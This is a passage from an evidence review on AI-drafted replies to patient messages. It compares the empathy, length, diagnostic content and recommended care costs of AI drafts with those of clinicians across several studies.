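Results are less one-sided when researchers analyse the text itself. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions that physicians had answered on iCliniq, a telehealth website where patients pay for answers, and put them to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in May 2025. Two of the researchers labelled the sentences in each reply as neutral or as expressing anger, compassion, fear, guilt, hope or sadness, then ranked the labels by how much of the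 reply they covered.

Almost every reply from physicians and chatbots was mainly neutral, but the second- and third-ranked emotions differed. Compared with physicians' replies, ChatGPT's had 80% lower odds of having hope as the second-ranked emotion, and Gemini's had 3.3 times the odds of having fear second. Gemini's replies also had 1.9 times the odds of having compassion third. By this measure, the chatbots' replies expressed a wider range of emotions, but only some of those emotions were comforting.

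The comparison of second-ranked emotions leaves out 13 of the 100 questions because the physicians' answers to them contained no emotion. Only one Gemini reply and no ChatGPT reply contained none. The odds therefore exclude the cases in which the physicians were most detached. The Dartmouth study found a similar share, with 15% of clinicians' replies lacking an empathetic sentence. Both studies suggest that one consistent difference between models and clinicians is that models rarely leave out emotion.

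One of the dermatology studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review also counted phrases expressing appreciation, acknowledgement or compassion in replies by dermatologists and by Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google. The dermatologists used more of these phrases overall, but the model used more that expressed compassion.

### How far length explains the ratings

In nearly all of this research, the AI replies were much longer. Gemini averaged 889 words on the iCliniq questions, ChatGPT 477 and the physicians 194. A longer reply has more room for sympathy, and its length may suggest that someone put effort into it. *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that length predicted how compassionate raters found a response, and recommends thorough replies for that reason.

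Ayers and colleagues checked whether length explained their result. When they kept only physicians' answers longer than the median, the raters' preference for the chatbot fell from 79% to 71%, and when they kept only the longest quarter, it fell to 62%. The adjustment was incomplete because the longest quarter of physicians' answers began at 62 words, while three-quarters of the chatbot's answers had at least 168. The preference might have fallen further if the lengths had been equal.

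A plastic surgery study in Howcroft and colleagues' review came closer to a fair test by having medical students rate both full and brief replies from ChatGPT. The students rated the full replies, but not the brief ones, as significantly more empathetic than replies from surgeons and other staff. The study was small and could have missed a real difference, so it does not prove that brief AI replies are no more empathetic.

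Ruben and colleagues had research assistants score the replies from 1 to 3 on 13 features. The assistants did not know that AI had written any of them. The biggest difference was in how hurried the replies seemed, with the physicians scoring 2.42 and the chatbot 1.11. The chatbot also scored higher for acknowledging the patient's feelings (1.81 against 1.19) and for attending to what the patient had written (2.41 against 1.56). These scores also depend partly on length, because the assistants were to consider how often each feature appeared.

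Length matters less in the Dartmouth study's count, because a draft needs only one empathetic sentence to be counted as containing empathy. Dividing a model's recall by its precision roughly estimates how many sentences its drafts had for each sentence in the reference reply. By this estimate, zero-shot drafts on the ideal set were almost four times as long as the nurses' replies, and drafts by models trained on past replies were about the same length as the nurses' replies. The shorter drafts contained empathy at least as often as the longer ones. A hospital can therefore have brief drafts that still include an empathetic sentence, but the ratings from studies of long replies may not apply to them.

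### When patients know that AI was involved

Ruben and colleagues also varied what they told readers about who wrote each reply. Some readers of a chatbot's reply believed a physician had written it, and some readers of a physician's reply believed a chatbot had. The table gives the average empathy ratings.

| Actual author | Readers believed a physician wrote it | Readers believed a chatbot wrote it |
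|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Believing that a chatbot had written a reply lowered its rating by 0.35 points for the chatbot's replies and 0.25 for physicians'. The wording mattered more, since the chatbot's replies scored higher than physicians' even when both were correctly labeled. Trust ratings followed the same pattern. Readers gave the chatbot's replies 3.94 for trust when they believed a physician had written them and 3.58 when they knew a chatbot had, while physicians' replies scored 3.12 when correctly labeled.

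The analysis included only people who passed several checks, including remembering the stated author. It covered 978 readers who believed a physician wrote the reply and 476 who believed a chatbot did. If the researchers assigned equal numbers to each label, more people must have failed the checks in the chatbot groups, and those who remained may not be typical.

In another experiment, *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 US adults rated a fictional physician. When the description didn't mention AI, the physician averaged 4.00 for empathy and 3.88 for trustworthiness. When it mentioned AI for administrative work, the use closest to drafting messages, the averages were 3.80 and 3.66. Willingness to make an appointment was also lower, at 3.32 compared with 3.61. Mentioning AI for diagnosis or treatment had similar effects.

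*Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* also found that people trusted a doctor less after reading that the doctor used AI. Trust was highest when the doctor explicitly rejected AI. The effect held across age, gender, education and political party.

A 2026 experiment at Penn State suggests that people's reaction to a doctor's use of AI depends partly on whether the AI agrees with the doctor. In the experiment, 135 adults had an online session about stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor, who consulted an AI system for a second opinion. According to the university's account, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026), participants found the doctor's assessment more credible when the AI agreed with it. When the AI disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier.

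The closest parallel to a drafted message comes from outside medicine. *Generative AI as Third Agent* describes a study of "smart replies", the ready-made answers that some messaging apps suggest. People judged partners who used smart replies to be more cooperative when they did not know about the AI, but found partners less cooperative when they thought those partners were using it.

An AI-drafted portal reply differs from all these cases because a clinician signs it. The study by Ruben and colleagues gave readers only two possible authors, a chatbot or a physician. Readers gave their highest ratings to AI text under a physician's name, which is also what a patient sees when a clinic sends a draft unchanged and does not mention the AI. A clinic could get the full benefit only by not disclosing the AI's role, and it would then risk losing patients' trust if they found out. Mishuris and colleagues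 argue that health systems should set a formal policy on disclosure and measure its effect on trust, which none of the studies in Richter and colleagues' review measured directly.

### Help for busy clinicians, or a formula

On an optimistic view of these results, drafts help clinicians express empathy they already want to express. Preum told NEPM that all the clinicians interviewed for the study wanted to write empathetically. About a fifth of the replies in the real-time set had no empathetic sentence, and a draft would usually supply one. The clinician could keep it with little effort, and lay readers seem to respond to such wording even when they know its source.

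A sceptic would say that a sentence that appears in nearly every reply is formulaic and that patients will learn to ignore it. Each reader in the study by Ruben and colleagues saw only one reply, so the experiment could not detect this. Many patients write through the portal repeatedly, and a patient who has read "I'm sorry to hear that" ten times might reasonably doubt that anyone had read the message.

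Clinicians use stock phrases too. The three published examples of one Dartmouth clinician's replies, to patients with weakness, seasonal allergies and itchy eyes, all began with almost the same sentence, saying that the clinician was sorry about "these troubling symptoms". If patients discount stock phrases, they probably discount these as well. The sceptical argument is strongest where a draft replaces a specific remark, such as praise for cutting down on a medicine, with a general one.

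Warm wording can also make a bad answer more persuasive. Mishuris and colleagues cite a study from Richter and colleagues' review in which experts flagged some AI answers as potentially harmful, but patients rated those answers highly and could not tell them apart from the others. A clinician who checks only whether a draft sounds right could make the same mistake.

Preum has suggested a compromise in which the software would "nudge" doctors to show more understanding. For example, it might point out that a patient sounds frightened and leave the doctor to decide what to write. This would avoid some of the problems of disclosure because the words would be the doctor's own, but the doctor would have to spend time writing them.

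The researchers propose nudges for the themes on which clinicians differ most. Empathy is a weak candidate by that standard, because the three clinicians' replies matched one another better on it than on most other themes. Contingency planning would be a more obvious choice. The researchers did not test nudges, but their form had a labelled box for empathy that worked somewhat like one. The nurses' replies still often lacked empathy.

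## What the study found about diagnosis and treatment in drafts

The local models' drafts contained medical opinions and plans far more often than clinicians' replies did. With the zero-shot prompt, 89% of the drafts included medical assessment and 82% included planning, compared with 34% and 19% of clinicians' replies. NEPM attributed the finding to all six models in the study, but Seegmiller and colleagues published these rates only for the three local ones.

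### How large the gap is

The clinicians' figures are averages over three sets of replies, written by different people in different conditions.

| Replies | Written by | Medical assessment | Medical planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time set | 196 clinicians | 38% | 27% |
| Ideal set | 4 nurses | 31% | 24% |
| Synthetic set | 1 physician | 33% | 5% |
| Average of the three sets | | 34% | 19% |
| Zero-shot drafts, averaged over the same sets | 3 local models | 89% | 82% |

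All three groups of clinicians offered an assessment in about a third of their replies, whether or not they had ample time. The physician did so about as often as the nurses, so the nurses' narrower role probably explains little of the gap in assessment. Rates of planning varied more, and the physician's rate of 5% lowers the average.

The gap remains when the drafts are compared with replies that patients actually received. The paper gives the models' rates only as averages over the three sets, but these averages limit how low the rate in any one set could be. Even if every draft in the other two sets contained an assessment, at least 67% of the drafts in the real-time set must have too, compared with 38% of the clinicians' replies. The same calculation for planning gives a minimum of 46% for the drafts, compared with 27% for the clinicians' replies.

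The drafts' length accounts for some of the difference, since a long draft has more room for every theme. But length does not explain all of it, because it would also have raised the figures for logistics and contingency plans. The drafts included logistics about as often as clinicians did (59% against 56%) and contingency plans slightly less often (18% against 22%).

### What the frontier models probably did

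The paper does not report how often Claude, Gemini and GPT-OSS included each theme, so readers can only infer it from the models' theme scores on the synthetic set. With the zero-shot prompt, all three scored 0.50 for assessment and averaged 0.10 for planning. A model that included both themes in every draft would get the same scores.

The assessment score of 0.50 is good evidence that the three models offered an assessment in nearly every draft. A model that offered one in only 31 drafts, and agreed with the physician in 16 of them, would also score 0.50. But each model got this score with both prompts, and more selective models would be unlikely to do so six times. The local models also averaged 0.50 on this set.

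The planning scores are much weaker evidence because the physician rarely included planning. A model that included planning in a random half of its drafts would score about 0.09, almost the same as one that always included it. Gemini's zero-shot score of 0.12 rules out planning in every draft, since that score is only possible with planning in about 80 of the 100 drafts or fewer. The frontier models may have proposed tests and treatments as often as the local ones, but we can't establish that from their scores.

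### What doctors mean by overdiagnosis and overtreatment

*Overdiagnosis in primary care* (Kale and Korenstein, 2018) defines overdiagnosis as the diagnosis of a condition that would never have caused symptoms or harm if it had gone unrecognized, such as some slow-growing cancers of the breast, prostate, thyroid and lung. It differs from a wrong diagnosis because the patient does have the condition. The patient may still suffer from the side effects of treatment, from anxiety or from the cost.

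*How to conduct research on overdiagnosis* distinguishes two kinds of overtreatment. One is treating an overdiagnosed condition, which cannot improve the patient's prognosis. The other is giving a treatment that, according to the best evidence, does not help the patient's condition, such as an antibiotic for a cold.

Dartmouth's own example of a poor draft, the reply to the woman with constant nausea, risked a missed diagnosis rather than overdiagnosis or overtreatment. The physician suspected she might be pregnant, and if she was, the draft had overlooked the cause of her nausea.

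### From a sentence in a draft to a harmed patient

A draft could contribute to overdiagnosis or overtreatment through a chain of events:

1. The draft contains an assessment or a plan.
2. The assessment names a new condition, or the plan proposes a test or treatment.
3. The clinician leaves that part in the reply.
4. The patient or the clinic acts on it, and a diagnosis or treatment follows.
5. The condition would never have harmed the patient, or the treatment's expected benefit does not justify its harm or cost.

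A draft could lead to overdiagnosis if it suggested a scan for neck pain, the clinician agreed, and the scan revealed a tiny thyroid cancer that would never have grown. Seegmiller and colleagues measured only how often drafts contained an assessment or a plan, and did not test any of the later steps.

An assessment in a draft need not involve a new diagnosis. English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*, followed the use of GPT-4 drafts in nine clinics of a Colorado health system. One patient asked what to do about swollen knuckles in the morning. The draft said this is common in rheumatoid arthritis, a diagnosis it took from the doctor's last note, and suggested gentle exercises, a warm compress and continuing the prescribed medicines. A theme count would probably include this draft under both assessment and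 planning, though it contains no new diagnosis or drug.

Another draft from the same clinics is closer to what critics fear. A patient described a thin yellowish liquid running from one nostril. The draft mentioned sinus infection and allergies, then said the cause could be a leak of the fluid around the brain and asked the patient to come in as soon as possible. English and colleagues commented that this might suit a neurosurgery clinic but was not clinically relevant at the clinic the patient had written to. The software had no information about the clinic's specialty. If an examination had found no leak, the patient would have had a worrying and perhaps unnecessary visit, but not an overdiagnosis.

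Clinicians can also stop a suggestion before it reaches the patient. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, describe a patient in San Diego with elbow pain. The draft mentioned an x-ray or physical therapy as options to decide on at the next appointment. The physician kept only the draft's opening sentence, told the patient that x-rays were unlikely to show much without a recent injury, and asked to examine the elbow first. The physician's reply was more cautious, but it also contained a medical opinion and a plan, so counting themes would probably make the two texts look similar and hide the disagreement about the x-ray.

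Clinics differ in how much they use the drafts. Staff in Colorado used 12% of 21,323 drafts. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* that clinicians at a hospital outside the English-speaking world started from the draft in 58% of cases. Those who kept more than a tenth of the draft typically kept most of it. A doubtful suggestion could therefore reach a patient, but these figures don't show how often that happens.

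Even a full record of what happened to each patient might not show whether overdiagnosis had occurred. Bulliard and Chiolero (2015), in *Screening and overdiagnosis*, note that doctors can rarely identify it in an individual. Nobody can observe how a treated patient's condition would have developed without treatment. Carter (2017), in *Overdiagnosis*, argues that a rise in diagnoses across a population is insufficient evidence without data on the benefits and harms of those diagnoses. The Dartmouth figures are even less direct evidence, because they count replies that discuss medical matters instead of counting diagnoses. A direct test would be to give drafts to some clinics but not others, then compare their patients' diagnoses, treatments and later health.

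### What the paper claims and what the radio report claims

The paper says only that such behaviour "can lead to overdiagnosis and over-treatment", citing two earlier articles. Kale and Korenstein's review appeared years before hospitals began using language models to draft replies, and the causes it lists include screening, advanced diagnostic technology, financial incentives and broader definitions of disease. *Achieving large-scale clinician adoption of AI-enabled decision support*, by Scott, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024), is about software, mostly based on statistical models, that helps clinicians make decisions. Both are reasonable background for the concern, but they leave the link between drafted messages and unnecessary diagnoses as a hypothesis.

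NEPM dropped the "can" in its headline and wrote that AI "overdiagnoses and overtreats". Preum's remarks in the same report were also stronger than the paper's claims. Preum said models tend to go straight to the cause of a patient's pain and to overtreat, for example by telling the patient to take a medication, while clinicians are much more cautious.

The remark about causes fits the assessment figures if "diagnosing" covers any explanation of a symptom or test result. The remark about medication has less support because the paper does not count drug recommendations separately from blood tests and other instructions. Preum also said that clinicians usually ask questions to narrow down a diagnosis. That describes the synthetic set well, but of the replies clinicians actually sent, 38% offered an assessment and only 5% asked about symptoms.

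### Why the models offer more

Seegmiller and colleagues suggest that models assess and plan so often because their general training rewards safety and helpfulness. They did not test this intuition, but the mechanism is plausible. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's choices between alternative answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people making these choices commonly mistake length for helpfulness and may prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. Both errors could favor a draft that names a cause and a remedy over one that asks a question, which gives the person choosing nothing useful yet.

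Developers can change what they reward. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) describes a method in which people answer the model's question and then judge the final response it leads to. The question can be preferred to a direct answer if it leads to a better result. In a tie, the direct answer is preferred so that the model does not learn to ask needlessly.

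The instruction to reply as the patient's doctor may also be a cause, since people expect opinions and prescriptions from doctors. The thematic prompt may have added to the effect, because its examples of what good replies may contain included explaining the causes of symptoms and the reasons for prescribing a drug. With that prompt, the local models included assessment in 94% of drafts and planning in 79%, even though it also described good replies as typically concise.

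However, the instruction cannot be the whole cause. The researchers kept the same one-line instruction to write "as a doctor" when they trained the local models on past replies, yet assessment fell to 23% of drafts and planning to 26%. The instruction's effect on a model without this training depends on the kind of reply the model has learned to associate with doctors.

Commercial drafting tools use different instructions and may have different faults. Some of the San Diego physicians complained that the drafts focused too much on recommending appointments, which is almost the opposite of diagnosing by message. English and colleagues suggest that drafting software may need to account for whether a nurse, a medical assistant or a physician will receive the draft. In their survey, 9 of 12 nurses said that the drafts let them handle more messages without forwarding them. Medical explanations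 in the drafts may be part of the reason, but they could also lead a nurse to send an opinion that no doctor has considered. Only half of the nurses agreed that the tool helped them stay within their scope of practice.

The gap also depends on what clinicians leave out of their replies. Seegmiller and colleagues point to clinicians' reluctance to treat patients through the portal and their preference for gathering information first, citing the 40 synthetic messages that three clinicians answered, almost always without a plan. The messages may partly explain why plans were so rare. In one, a patient reports some weakness and asks what might be causing it but doesn't say where it is or when it began, which leaves little basis for a treatment. Clinicians included a plan in about a quarter of their replies to real messages.

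Clinicians can also postpone a decision until they have examined the patient, as the San Diego physician did with the painful elbow. The researchers asked each model for a single reply, and a model that responds as if it had only one chance to help will tend to include everything it can in the draft.

### When extra explanation may help

Patients often write because they want an opinion. In one synthetic message, a patient who has had itchy eyes for weeks asks whether to stay on the usual medicines or try something else. The two published clinician replies ask several questions and direct the patient to call for an appointment, in one case only if the symptoms persist or get worse, but neither answers the patient's question. A draft that suggested an alternative would contain planning that the clinicians left out but the patient had asked for.

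The clinicians may have been right not to suggest treatment, since they did not know what the patient had already tried. But a reply without a treatment plan does not necessarily lead to less medical care. The patient with itchy eyes may make a clinic visit that a simple suggestion would have avoided. An explanation can also discourage unnecessary care, as when the San Diego physician explained why an x-ray was unlikely to help.

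The amount of treatment clinicians usually recommend is not necessarily the right amount. *How artificial intelligence can help us ‘Choose Wisely’* cites estimates that 30% of health care in Canada and the United States has no clinical value, and discusses using AI to reduce such care. If those estimates are roughly right, a draft could match a clinician's reply exactly and still recommend useless care.

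Some evaluators have liked fuller drafts. Guo and colleagues report that raters often considered AI replies at least as informative as clinicians' replies. Dartmouth describes the models as more thorough than hurried physicians, and Preum suggested that AI could help doctors answer patients' questions more effectively.

The strongest support for this view comes from *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, a Mayo Clinic study of messages from cancer patients. Six clinicians rated drafts without knowing which system had produced them. Their average ratings for overall quality, out of five, were 4.39 for a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.27 for one built on GPT-4.1 and 2.95 for Epic's tool. They judged that about 70% of the drafts from the first two systems needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. The differences were largest for completeness and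 empathy.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the frontier models in the Dartmouth study, where about four-fifths of its draft text had no match in the physician's reply. The two results are compatible because a clinician may accept an explanation they would not have written themselves if it is already in the draft. The Mayo systems also had an advantage because they could search the hospital's records for relevant facts. The researchers also chose messages that called for clinical interpretation, where an explanation is more likely to be appropriate.

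The Mayo raters did not compare the drafts with clinicians' replies, and the researchers did not count assessments or plans, so the high scores may have had other causes. The raters also agreed least about correctness. Their agreement was 0.25, compared with 0.58 for completeness, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Such low agreement among clinicians is a reason for caution when the added text explains a symptom or recommends a drug.

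## Whether AI recommends more care than doctors in other tests

The Dartmouth study counted how often drafts discussed a diagnosis or a plan, but it did not list the tests, drugs and referrals they proposed. Other researchers have made such lists, usually from full medical cases instead of portal messages. They found that AI systems generally recommended more care than physicians chose. Studies that used specialists' judgement or clinical guidelines as the standard also found that physicians had left out care some patients needed.

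### What AI treatment plans would cost

In a 2026 study in *NEJM AI*, Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues directly compared care plans written by AI systems with those of the treating physicians. They gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits in the United States, with identifying details removed. Each system read the patient's information and wrote its own plan, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026). The researchers used separate language models to pick out the orders in both sets of plans, then priced every test and referral at 2026 Medicare rates.

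Plans from the 20 general-purpose systems cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans. Averages for individual systems ranged from $209 to $599, according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026), so even the lowest was more than twice the physicians' average. Yesil's *AI Medical Suggestions Cost Triple Human Doctors* (2026) reports that plans from the other four systems, which were built specifically for medicine, cost 2.7 to 3.5 times as much as the physicians' plans.

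| Average per visit | Physicians | General-purpose AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | $71 | $176 |
| Referrals (total minus tests) | $26 | $138 |
| Total | $97 | $314 |
| New medications | 0.59 | 1.14 |

Tests and referrals each made up about half of the gap in dollars, but referrals rose more steeply, to about five times the physicians' level. The gap doesn't include the price of the extra drugs, which would widen it. The near-doubling of new medications is also better evidence for Sarah Preum's remark about models telling patients to take a medication than anything in the Dartmouth paper.

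Most of the extra testing came from the 133 visits (66.5% of the total) where the physician had ordered no tests. TechTarget reports that the AI systems recommended tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, or roughly 60 to 105 visits depending on the system, and each system agreed with the physician about the rest. Stanford Health Policy's statement that every system recommended testing in those visits could suggest that they did so every time.

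The added tests were often a standard set: a blood count, a metabolic panel, and tests of blood sugar, thyroid function and cholesterol. Ordering these without a specific reason can lead to overdiagnosis, because each abnormal result may prompt another test. Laboratories commonly set the normal range for a measurement so that 95% of healthy people fall within it. A comprehensive metabolic panel has 14 measurements. If these varied independently, about half of healthy people would have at least one abnormal result. The measurements are related, so the true share is lower, but still well above 5%.

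When the researchers also told the systems to consider cost, the average fell from 3.2 to 2.5 times the physicians' level, according to Yesil. Telling them to be parsimonious but safe lowered it to 1.4 times. The second instruction removed about four-fifths of the gap. It seems a hospital could avoid much of the excess by changing its prompt, but these figures don't show whether the systems dropped useless tests or useful ones.

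Aran and colleagues compare the pattern to defensive medicine, in which physicians order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. They do not consider all the extra care wasteful. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans added care that clinical guidelines recommend and the physician had omitted.

The comparison may exaggerate the gap. The physicians had examined their patients, while the AI systems had only written information. A plan might also include a thyroid test "if the fatigue persists", and a program that lists orders could count this as a test for today. On the other hand, the notes came from MTSamples, a public collection that some of the systems may have been trained on, which would tend to make their plans more like the physicians'. The cost estimates also assume that clinicians would follow the plans in full, which they often would not.

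### Deciding who needs care

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested simpler decisions in *Sense and Sensitivity*. They asked five models three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether the patient should come in to be seen, and whether the patient needed a test, scan, referral or other medical resource.

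The benchmark has 1,954 cases in up to five versions each, making 6,232 scenarios. They include the Reddit questions that Ayers and colleagues used in their study of empathy. They also include simulated messages from cancer patients with chart summaries, and these closely resemble the Dartmouth material. Most of the others are exam-style cases. Ten physicians answered the same questions for 2,454 of the scenarios, producing 7,356 annotations. For each case, the majority answer of three physicians who read the original version counted as correct.

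| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Change in accuracy after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | 0.89 | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 0.90 | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | 0.88 | −13.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | 0.71 | −3.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | 0.74 | −14.2 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | 0.66 | −1.3 points |

Three of the models were about as accurate as individual physicians, even though the physicians' votes had set the standard. But a model can recommend too much care and still have high accuracy, because the same answer was right for most patients. A model that always gave the more common answer would score about 84% or 85%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of correct answers among patients for whom the right answer was yes and the share among those for whom it was no.

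If most patients in the benchmark needed to be seen, which is likely given the kinds of cases, the published figures imply that Llama identified nearly all of the patients who needed a visit but only about 38% of those who did not. Physicians identified about 90% of the patients who did not need a visit, and GPT-4o about 94%. At least on this question, GPT-4o did not recommend unnecessary care more often than physicians did.

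Gourabathina and colleagues also plot a harm rate against an overburden rate. The harm rate mainly measures missed care, such as telling a patient who needs treatment to stay at home. The overburden rate measures unnecessary escalation, such as calling in a patient who could safely have stayed at home. Physicians had low rates of both. Most models had higher overburden rates than physicians, and the gap often grew when the researchers changed the wording of the case. But in some conditions DeepSeek had high rates of both errors, and on the question of home care, Qwen had a lower overburden rate than several other models but sometimes a much higher harm rate.

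The rewording changed or removed the patient's gender, or made the patient sound more emotional or less certain. The last column of the table includes only cases in which most physicians gave the same answer before and after the change. Some models were much less consistent. Neither the physicians nor the models recommended tests for a patient who had stomach pain after a spicy lunch. After small changes in wording, such as "I might have" and "possibly spicy", all five models recommended tests, but the physicians still did not.

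A hesitant tone could also lead models to recommend less care. A cancer patient reported a week of pain and difficulty when swallowing, and physicians wanted the patient to come in and have tests. When the researchers made the message slightly more tentative, four of the five models no longer recommended either. Real patients often write tentatively, so the same drafting tool could recommend too much care in some replies and too little in others.

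All five models came out in 2024 or 2025. GPT-4o's result suggests that even models from this period don't necessarily recommend too much care. But its accuracy dropped after rewording, which shows that a good average can depend on how patients write.

### Harm from care left out

Neither study could show whether the physicians had made the right decision. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of 29 physicians, most of them specialists, to judge possible actions in 100 real cases where primary care physicians had asked specialists for advice. The researchers listed 4,249 actions across the cases, such as ordering a urine culture or starting an antibiotic. The panel rated whether each action would do more good than harm, and how serious the harm would be if a doctor wrongly took or omitted it.

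Of the 31 models the researchers tested, the worst made at least one potentially severe error in 22% of cases, and the best in about 9%. Of all severe errors, 76.6% were omissions, such as not recommending a critical test. An imaginary model that only reassured the patient would have risked severe harm in about 29% of cases, more than any real model.

The share of omissions partly reflects how the researchers built the test. If a program had picked actions at random, 63.9% of its severe errors would have been omissions. The models still left out important care more often than chance would explain. A drafting tool that simply recommended less care could make this problem worse.

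Wu and colleagues also measured what they call restraint, which is close to the opposite of overtreatment. They took the recommended actions that the panel had rated either appropriate or uncertain, and calculated the share rated appropriate. Scores ranged from 45% to 69%, so between about a third and just over half of these recommendations were rated uncertain. The most restrained model, o3 mini, was also the least complete, recommending all the highly appropriate actions in only 28% of cases, compared with 67% for the most complete model. Across 176 models and combinations of models, overall safety was highest at moderate levels of restraint.

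Ten internal medicine physicians answered 30 of the cases without AI. The average model scored 15.6 percentage points higher than they did on completeness, and the best model scored 9.7 points higher on safety. The researchers found no difference in restraint. This is the best evidence against the view that models merely add useless care to what a doctor would recommend, though with so few physicians, the study could have missed a moderate difference. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues more generally that comparisons based on text-only cases handicap physicians, who normally see and question the patient.

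The choice of cases probably explains much of the difference between the NOHARM and *NEJM AI* results. A primary care physician had already decided that each NOHARM patient's problem needed a specialist's opinion, so doing nothing was often dangerous. In the *NEJM AI* study, physicians ordered no tests for two-thirds of patients. A portal inbox also contains many minor problems, which give a model more chances to recommend too much care and fewer to miss something serious.

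Two of the frontier models in the Dartmouth study did well on NOHARM. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest safety score, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the five models with the fewest severe errors. A model can therefore do well on difficult cases that need action and still offer a medical opinion where a clinician would have asked the patient a question.

### Tests and prescriptions in virtual urgent care

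Physicians also left out needed care in a study of real visits. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues examined 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic, in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, April 2025). Before each video visit, the patient answered about 25 questions in a chat. An AI system then suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals, which the physician could see by scrolling down.

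Four physicians reviewed the cases and rated 77.1% of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67.1% of the treating physicians' decisions. They rated 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the treating physicians' decisions as potentially harmful. They rated the two equally in about two-thirds of visits.

K Health, which developed the AI, paid for the study, and eight of the 11 authors worked there. Its employees helped extract and analyse the data and carry out the reviews. Cedars-Sinai, where two of the other authors worked, runs the clinic with K Health as a joint venture. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. In 114 of 199 cases where the AI and the physician had disagreed, the first two reviewers' ratings differed so much that a third had to join them.

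The system's recommendations came from specialised statistical models trained on health records and from rules based on guidelines, not from a chatbot. It gave no full recommendation when its confidence about whether a patient needed emergency care was low, and the researchers excluded those 133 visits. A general language model that always answers might do worse.

Still, counting recommendations as "more" or "less" care can mislead. The reviewers explained their ratings in 111 cases where the AI and the physician differed and at least one had made a poor choice. The most common criticism, in 22.8% of these cases, was that the physician had omitted a test or prescribed treatment without enough evidence. For a patient with repeated urinary infections, for example, the better choice was to test the urine before choosing an antibiotic. In another 16.3%, physicians had departed from guidelines,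 such as by prescribing antibiotics for viral infections. The AI's recommendations in such cases could include more testing but less overtreatment.

Zeltzer and colleagues found that the AI's most common fault was unnecessary referral to an emergency department, which occurred in 8.0% of the 111 cases. For example, it referred young, healthy patients with COVID-19. But physicians omitted a needed in-person referral in 15.2% of the cases, compared with 5.9% for the AI.

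### Finding a diagnosis at lower cost

Some reports describe AI that reaches diagnoses at lower cost than doctors do. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) includes choosing tests with cost in mind among the tasks at which language models reportedly outperform physicians. It cites a "diagnostic orchestrator" that improved accuracy at lower cost. The medical reference service epocrates describes what may be the same system, and reports that it reached correct diagnoses more often while cutting testing costs by about 19%.

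These claims do not necessarily conflict with the *NEJM AI* study. Researchers usually test diagnostic systems on difficult cases with a known answer, where a good system saves money by choosing the right test early. In an ordinary visit, the cheapest correct decision may be to order nothing, but that decision earns no credit on these diagnostic tests.

Training can change how much a model spends on a diagnosis. *MedAction* (2026) compared three models on 100 hard cases, pricing their tests with Medicare fee schedules. Qwen3.5-27B got 46% right at an average cost of $841. After the researchers trained it to investigate cases over several turns, it got 70% right at $1,011. OpenAI's o3-mini got 62% right at $1,162. Extra tests can therefore be worth their cost when they help find the answer, but the comparison included no doctors.

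In a study in *Science*, a model matched or exceeded attending physicians at diagnosing real emergency patients at early decision points. The researchers cautioned that a model might name the right diagnosis but also make unnecessary suggestions, according to Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026).

*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a study of advice for patients with head and neck cancer, gives a more extreme example. A small model from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, which the Dartmouth researchers also used, recommended an additional scan for several patients. It never recommended palliative treatment, which aims to relieve symptoms when a cure is unlikely, and suggested more investigation instead.

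Evidence on the newest models is thin. The models in NOHARM and the MIT benchmark all predate 2026, and neither Stanford Health Policy nor TechTarget names the 24 systems in the *NEJM AI* study. According to Epocrates, the comparison it covers describes its own models as largely outdated and says that many researchers gave the models no instructions suited to the task, which made them look worse than they were. The large effect of one instruction in the *NEJM AI* study supports that point. But all 24 systems in that study recommended costlier care than the physicians, so the excess did not come from a few weak models.

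### When the physician's decision is the standard

The *NEJM AI* study measures how far AI plans depart from physicians' plans, not how much care is wasted. An AI plan looks too expensive if it includes a recommended test that the physician forgot, and looks normal if it includes the same useless scan that the physician ordered. The $97 average also isn't a fixed standard for proper care. Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026) note that clinicians have long treated similar patients very differently, despite decades of efforts to standardise care.

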